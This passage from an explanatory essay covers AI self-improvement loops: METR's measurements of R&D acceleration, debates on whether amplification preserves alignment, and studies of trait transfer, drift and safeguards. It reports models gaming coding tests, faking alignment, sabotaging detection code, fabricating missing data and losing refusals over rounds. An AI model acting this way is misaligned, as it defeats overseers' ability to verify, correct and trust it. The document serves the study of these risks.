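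Lambert's argument is strongest for work where nobody can agree on a score. He compares research with writing, where models improved up to a certain level of human taste and then mostly stopped. But friction only lowers the efficiency of a round, so research can still accelerate. If research would have doubled in speed without friction, and friction wasted a quarter of that gain, it would still be 1.75 times as fast. Whether it kept accelerating would depend on how quickly the remaining problems got harder, and Lambert offers examples on that point but no measurements.

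### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provided limited measurements in November 2026. METR is a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems and assesses their risks. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computation, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with employees.

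METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The most important public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

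*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) attributes METR's higher figure to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that it might be overestimating the acceleration because the index focuses on tasks that are easy to verify, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

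Comparing two periods can't show whether the pace is still rising. The 1.9 figure would fit either a steady rate about twice the old one or progress that is still accelerating, and only continued acceleration would support Mowshowitz's extrapolation. The result does count against Lambert's expectation of roughly linear progress, at least over these two and a half years, but it comes from the well-specified tasks on which he already expected AI to help most.

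METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the extra progress, AI assistance added 0.8 times the old rate and other causes added 0.2 times. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made important contributions on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

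In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and one person's speed doesn't translate directly into a company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. One would also expect the gap between 12 and 2 if some parts of the work had hardly sped up.

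METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computation or new methods would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if Anthropic had enough good data, model-written text may not be the reason, since the company might have bought more human data, used its existing data more efficiently or built more tasks for reinforcement learning.

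Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the exact causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that revealing them would give other developers "a roadmap". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

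METR's access allowed it to contradict Anthropic on some points, which makes it less likely that METR merely repeated what the company wanted to hear. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

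METR's published conclusions don't separate model-written training data from help with code and experiments, which is their greatest limitation as evidence about the reflective loop. The 80% covers all AI assistance, so model-written data could account for most of it or almost none.

The comparison could also fail to detect the loop's contribution, because developers were already training models on model-written reasoning during the earlier period, as DeepSeek did for R1 in January 2025. If such data added the same amount of progress per year before and after October 2025, it would explain none of the difference in pace between the two periods, even if it was important to progress in both.

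### What an outsider would need to see

Public rules on training data don't fill this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models there to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's 2025 template for that summary requires developers to state whether they used AI-generated data and to identify the models that generated it. This could reveal that one model trained on another's outputs, but not how many of the tokens were synthetic, how much thinking went into them, or whether they improved the model.

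A more useful disclosure would report, for each model, how many tokens its predecessor generated for the round, how many of them the verifier accepted, and how much computation generating and checking them took. Outsiders could then tell whether the developer had run the loop at all, and whether the computation per round was rising or falling.

They would also need an experiment to show that the data mattered. The developer could train four models with the same amount of computation, combining the old and new data with the old and new training methods. Suppose the results looked like this:

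| | Old training method | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 50% | 58% |
| New data | 53% | 64% |

The new data adds 3 points with the old method and 6 with the new one. The new method adds 8 points with the old data and 11 with the new data. Together they add 14 points, 3 more than the sum of what each adds alone, so any single figure for the data's share of the gain would be partly arbitrary. The table would still show that the data helped under both methods.

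Even a clear benefit from the data could have come from something other than reflection. The new data might contain more human feedback, cover more subjects or resemble the test more closely. To rule out these explanations, the developer would also need to train a model on a quickly written version of the data and test both models on quick answers.

Running these experiments in full on a frontier model would be expensive. Initial tests on smaller models could cost less, though a method that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one. An outside evaluator could also examine experiments the company had already run and publish only the differences in scores. Those differences would reveal much less about how to build the model than the evidence Anthropic withheld from METR's public report.

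## What repeated training does to a model's goals

A developer could show that the loop makes its models steadily more capable and still not know the models' goals. A model is *aligned* if it tries to do what the people responsible for it intend. Most verifiers don't test for alignment. A model whose goal is to help mathematicians and one whose only goal is high scores may write the same proof, and a proof checker will accept it from either.

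The loop could lead to catastrophe if errors in the models' goals persist from round to round while the models become too capable for people to judge their outputs. In an early round, a person reading some of the training data might notice that the model is slightly too willing to advise businesses to deceive customers. By round ten, the model may still have the same fault, but its advice may rest on reasoning that nobody can follow.

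Cotton-Barratt described how a fault like this could lead to an existential catastrophe. Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI systems that developers had selected for good results but whose aims they could not determine. Subtly misaligned systems could then hold most of the power in the world, and smarter ones might together turn on people. He was not comfortable putting the risk of such a catastrophe below 1%.

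### Alignment as an induction

Christiano's case for his loop as a safety method has the form of a mathematical induction, which proves something for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that each case implies the next:

1. The first model is aligned.
2. If a model is aligned, the amplified system built from it is aligned too.
3. If the amplified system is aligned, the model distilled from it is aligned too.

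If all three statements hold, the model is aligned after every round. Developers would never have to align a very powerful system from scratch, because the amplified version of the last aligned model would supervise the training of the next model.

The second statement depends on the kind of amplification. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano says that tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. Such a search looks for whatever scores highest on some measure, so if the measure is slightly wrong, a powerful search will find outcomes that score well but nobody wants. He thought letting a model think longer might be different. If a model already has the goal of being aligned, more thought could make it both smarter and better aligned, because it might notice where its first answer would have misled someone.

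### Yudkowsky's challenges to amplification

Yudkowsky set out his objections in 2018, and Christiano replied to them one by one. Yudkowsky's first objection was that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Suppose thousands of kind, honest people each carry out one small step of a computer program by hand, without knowing what the program does. If it designs a weapon, their kindness won't affect the design. He imagined a team of agents who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day and must stop when the day ends. If the team somehow invented an advanced method for training neural networks, no member would understand the method well enough to tell whether the team was using it to do good or harm.

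Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation inside a system, and that he wasn't relying on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do those kinds of optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that the scheme fails if a team of aligned agents can end up running a misaligned search. The disagreement was about whether people can divide hard thinking into pieces small enough for each worker to understand, and he hoped experiments on simple tasks would help settle it.

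This objection is stronger for some forms of reflection than for others. A model that writes a single long trace can read its whole argument, but each of the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem probably saw only a small part of the work.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is easier to check that an output does what someone asked than that it does nothing else. For example, anyone can test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to establish that the program doesn't also make the computer's memory emit a hidden radio signal. Christiano proposed that a smarter overseer with access to the weaker model's internal workings could look for such side effects, and that developers could search for situations in which a model would behave especially badly. He called both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them.

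Yudkowsky's last main objection was that imperfect copies of people could be dangerous. He thought a copy of a good person that differed only in being slightly less clever would probably be safe, but a copy that merely fooled a human judge could differ in any way the judge couldn't detect. Making sufficiently accurate copies might require a learning system so powerful that it would already be dangerous. He concluded that the scheme could produce an aligned superintelligence only if developers already had one. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real, but thought rival approaches faced most of them too. He aimed for the copies' mistakes to make them less competent without making them harmful.

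Language models have weakened this last objection for the first round of training, because pretraining on human text has produced fairly good imitations of human writing without first requiring a superintelligence. But in later rounds, the model imitates the outputs of earlier models, so there is no human behaviour to compare the imitation with.

### Why distillation may not preserve alignment

In the discussion of Christiano's essay, a commenter named Ofer argued that distillation was probably the hardest part to make safe. Ordinary supervised training adjusts a model until it reproduces the training outputs, but it doesn't determine why the model produces them. Suppose the amplified system writes honest reports because it aims to be honest. A model trained on those reports might learn to be honest, or it might learn to write whatever a careful reader will accept. Both goals lead to the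 same reports as long as readers catch every lie, so the training data fits both equally well. The reports would differ once the model could deceive its readers.

Wei Dai, another participant, pointed to remedies that Christiano had proposed, including training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, formal verification and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. Ofer doubted that a developer using them could keep up with less careful rivals. He gave a 5% chance that OpenAI would need at most twice as long to build a generally capable system this way as it would if it ignored safety, and a 60% chance that it would need at most 100 times as long. Christiano had been more optimistic in 2017, when he put the chance that his basic strategy could eventually train harmless, state-of-the-art agents at up to 50%. Both men made these guesses years before anyone had trained a model like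 DeepSeek-R1.

A model trained to copy an amplified system's answers has limited room to depart from them, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning to get high ratings from that system can find any output that the system overrates. Many current loops use reinforcement learning, so they lose some of the safety that imitation was supposed to provide.

### Readable aims and trained-in aims

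Cotton-Barratt thought that when a language model is part of a system that pursues a goal, it matters a great deal where the goal comes from. Developers can write the goal in ordinary language in the software around the model. The software prompts the model for a plan, passes each step back to it and stores the results as text. People can then read the goal and the plans, and change the goal by editing a sentence. Alternatively, developers can train a model on its success at large tasks until it pursues goals effectively. Its aims are then somewhere in the weights, where people can't read them.

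Cotton-Barratt found the first approach promising and the second frightening. He recommended using finetuning for local qualities, such as truthful and helpful answers, and avoiding heavy selection for success in the outside world. He also worried about combining the two, because a model with trained-in aims might have reasons to write misleading plans. He recognised that systems optimised end to end might outperform readable ones, as general learning methods have often beaten hand-built designs in AI.

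The reflective loop moves thinking from readable text into the weights. Suppose a user asks a model whether a hospital should buy a new scanner. In its trace, the model compares costs and waiting times, and notes that the user seems to want a yes. Someone reading the trace can spot that last consideration and discount it. If developers train the next model only on the final answers to many such questions, it may learn to favour the answer the user wants without writing anything that reveals this. When someone asks for its reasons, it will write some, but they may not be what produced the answer.

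The problem grows with each round because the next model may use this quick judgment as a starting point for longer reasoning. To find out where the judgment came from, an auditor would need the traces from the earlier round, and after ten rounds the argument might be spread over ten sets of traces.

Training on whole traces would keep more of the reasoning visible, but the model would remain slow. Developers can also store each trace alongside the training example it produced. To find out what distillation changed, they can compare the old model's answers after plenty of thinking time with the new model's quick answers to the same questions. This won't reveal errors that both models share.

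### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even if people read all the training data, they might miss something that affects a model's aims. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, they prompted a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it generate unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. They then finetuned a student model on that data, and the student sometimes acquired the trait even though the data never mentioned it. In one test, training on numbers from a teacher prompted to love owls raised the rate at which a model named owls as its favourite animal from 12% to about 60%.

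The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This limits the danger of training on an unrelated model's text, but in the reflective loop, a model trains on the outputs of a closely related model, often an earlier version of itself.

Ordinary prose can also pass traits from a teacher model to a student. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher that loved a particular animal to paraphrase text without changing its meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised a student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may acquire traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the original trait can miss.

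Most of these traits are harmless, but Gisler and colleagues note that models also transmitted misaligned behaviour in earlier work. It is less clear how far the effect extends to other kinds of training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common finetuning method that trains a small add-on to the weights. If that is right, the risk may be lower in a loop that retrains all the weights.

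### Reward gaming that spreads

A model that learns to game its tests may also change in ways unrelated to the tests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its researchers had given a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

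Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when using tools to carry out tasks. Telling the model during training that gaming these particular tasks was acceptable was simpler and worked better. The model still gamed them, but most of the other misbehaviour didn't appear. One explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate gaming the tasks with being a character who cheats.

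The researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks where those methods would work, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. But program tests are among the most common verifiers in self-improvement loops, and the result suggests that a flaw in those tests could damage a model's goals as well as its coding.

### Safety decline in self-training models

Models can become less safe even when nothing in their training data looks harmful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. The Absolute Zero models had trained on programming tasks they set themselves, and AgentGen had trained on planning tasks in environments it had generated. Every model scored worse on safety tests after self-training. The researchers also repeated Absolute Zero's training on two models for 200 steps,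 testing each every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

SEAgent, a computer-use agent that learned from tasks of increasing difficulty, began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and to click on fraudulent websites it had previously avoided. Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the Absolute Zero models with additional safety training, but its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

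In another experiment, a coding agent's weights stayed fixed, but it summarised strategies from its past work and read them before new tasks. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling agents to treat such memories as references, not rules, raised the rate to 66.9%. If developers trained a model on lessons like these, as some of the reflection methods do, the problem might become part of the weights, where they could no longer fix it by deleting a file.

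*SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues compared agents before and after self-improvement without showing that self-improvement caused the failures. It also cites earlier findings that harmless finetuning can weaken a model's safety training. A fairer test would train a second copy of the model on the same amount of human-written code. If that copy's safety fell as far, the decline would be a side effect of further training in general, though a self-improvement loop would still have to deal with it in every round.

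Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, come closer to isolating the loop's effect. They used self-distillation in which the teacher's hint was a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". After each update, the changed model also served as the next teacher. They trained on only 20 harmful prompts, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely, and then measured how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests.

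| Training with the cue "Excellent" | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 31% |
| Harmful prompts, answers written with the cue | 94% | 97% |
| Selected harmless prompts, answers written with the cue | 70% | 83% |
| Selected harmless prompts, answers written without the cue | 70% | 53% |

Performance on mathematics and instruction-following did not decline, so a developer who tracked only those would have noticed nothing. The effect was worse in larger Qwen3 models. Compliance still rose, from 31% to as much as 64%, when the fixed cue was replaced with comments from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals.

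The cues did not raise compliance in the original models, so the cause must be less direct than repeated updates adding to a small initial increase. Random harmless prompts didn't produce the effect, so the researchers had to search for harmless prompts that would push the model in the wrong direction. They also reported each model at the point in training where its harm scores were highest. The percentages therefore show how far a model can drift in unfavourable conditions, and ordinary self-training may cause much less harm.

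Both studies mostly measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and a model can stop refusing them without acquiring a harmful aim of its own. The studies are therefore good evidence that repeated training can wear away behaviour that developers carefully trained in, but weaker evidence about what a very capable model would try to do.

### Using the loop to instil principles

The same process can also make models safer. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which starts from a list of written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to one of the principles and revises it. Developers then finetune a model on the revised answers. In a second stage, the model judges which of two answers follows a principle better. Developers train a reward model on those judgments and use it for reinforcement learning. The method applies amplification,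 selection and distillation to the model's behaviour. Human raters found the resulting model less harmful than one trained to be harmless using human ratings.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that the content of the added text matters. When the cue was "Do not help with my request", compliance with harmful requests fell or stayed about the same. Developers can therefore use added text to steer a loop, but they may steer it in a bad direction with text that seems harmless.

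Constitutional AI gets its outside information from principles that people wrote. Their wording can stay the same for 50 rounds, but the model that interprets them changes each time. If one round slightly narrows the model's idea of harm, the model will apply that narrower idea when it judges the next round's answers. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists value alignment and the reliability of a model's own judgments as open issues for methods of this type.

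AI systems might also help find and correct such errors. Chen and colleagues describe a system that ran four rounds of training on a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no human involvement. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while results on an outside test weren't improving, and it changed how it selected models. A safe loop needs this kind of correction, but the system could make it only because it had an outside test. The same survey cites a less encouraging study of seven leading models working as scientists. When the data they needed were missing, all seven made some up, and only some disclosed it.

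Weston and Foerster propose keeping people involved in every part of AI research, from choosing problems to evaluating results. They argue that this would be faster and safer than full automation, but they report no experiments. Human involvement will protect a loop only while people can understand enough of the work to notice when it goes wrong.

### How small losses add up

Christiano's induction requires each step to preserve alignment completely. Suppose instead that each round keeps 99% of what is right about a model's aims. After 50 rounds, about 61% (0.99^50) is left. Now suppose an outside check at the end of each round repairs some share of everything that has gone wrong so far.

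| Share of the errors repaired each round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 2% | 91% | 74% | 67% |
| 10% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The loss continues for as long as the loop does unless a check repairs some of the errors, in which case the loss settles at a fixed level. Even a weak check that repairs only a tenth of the errors each round keeps the total loss below 9%, however many rounds follow.

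The table assumes that the check can find every kind of error. If it can't detect errors in a tenth of what matters, that tenth will shrink to 61% of its original size after 50 rounds, even if the check repairs everything else perfectly. The check may also get weaker as the model's outputs become harder for people to judge, which would move the loop up the table.

The constant 1% loss is also an assumption. Christiano hoped that a nearly aligned model would correct its own mistakes, in which case an error might shrink by a tenth each round. But if a misaligned model selects data that makes the next model worse, the error might grow by a tenth each round, and a 1% error would pass 10% after 25 rounds. Nobody has measured whether errors in a model's aims shrink or grow in this way.

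### Safeguards at each step

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verifier | Wrong answers and some gaming | Bad aims behind correct answers |
| Audit of the data | Openly harmful or deceptive text | Traits that the content doesn't reveal |
| Evaluation between rounds | Changes in tested behaviour | Behaviour that appears only in other situations |
| Return to an earlier model | Damage that began after that model | Faults the earlier model already had |

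A verifier protects a training loop better if the model can't alter the verifier. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that an agent able to change its own software could also change any safety controls inside that software, so developers should keep the controls elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to test programs, selection rules and records of earlier rounds.

Subliminal learning limits what an audit can find by reading the data, but developers can also examine what the data does to a model. They could train a trial copy on part of the data and test it before using the rest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a faster first filter, which estimates how much each prompt would push a model towards unsafe answers. Adding more harmless data may not help, since mixing random harmless prompts with the harmful ones in their experiments didn't prevent the decline.

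Evaluations need to compare each model with the first one as well as the previous one. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and loses 1% of its refusals each round. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change after one round, a developer would need to test each model on roughly 2,300 requests. After ten rounds, about 90 requests per model would give the same chance of detecting the difference from the original. A developer who only compared neighbouring rounds with a small test could approve every round without noticing the decline.

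*SAHOO* (2026) combines several of these ideas. It measures how far a model has drifted in each cycle, sets the warning level from calibration data, and adds a term to the training objective that penalises breaking safety constraints. It also includes safeguards against a return to harmful behaviour. But a warning level set on early models might not suit much more capable ones. The tests must also cover the ways people will use the model, because Anthropic's cheating model would have passed a test made up only of conversations.

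If an evaluation reveals a fault, more safety training may hide it or only partly repair it, as Shao and colleagues found. Returning to an earlier model is more reliable, provided the developer has kept the weights and that model doesn't already have the fault. It also means giving up the capability gained since then, so a developer in a close race will be tempted to patch the newer model instead. Frequent evaluations reduce that temptation, because a developer that finds the fault after one round of training loses only that round's gains by going back.
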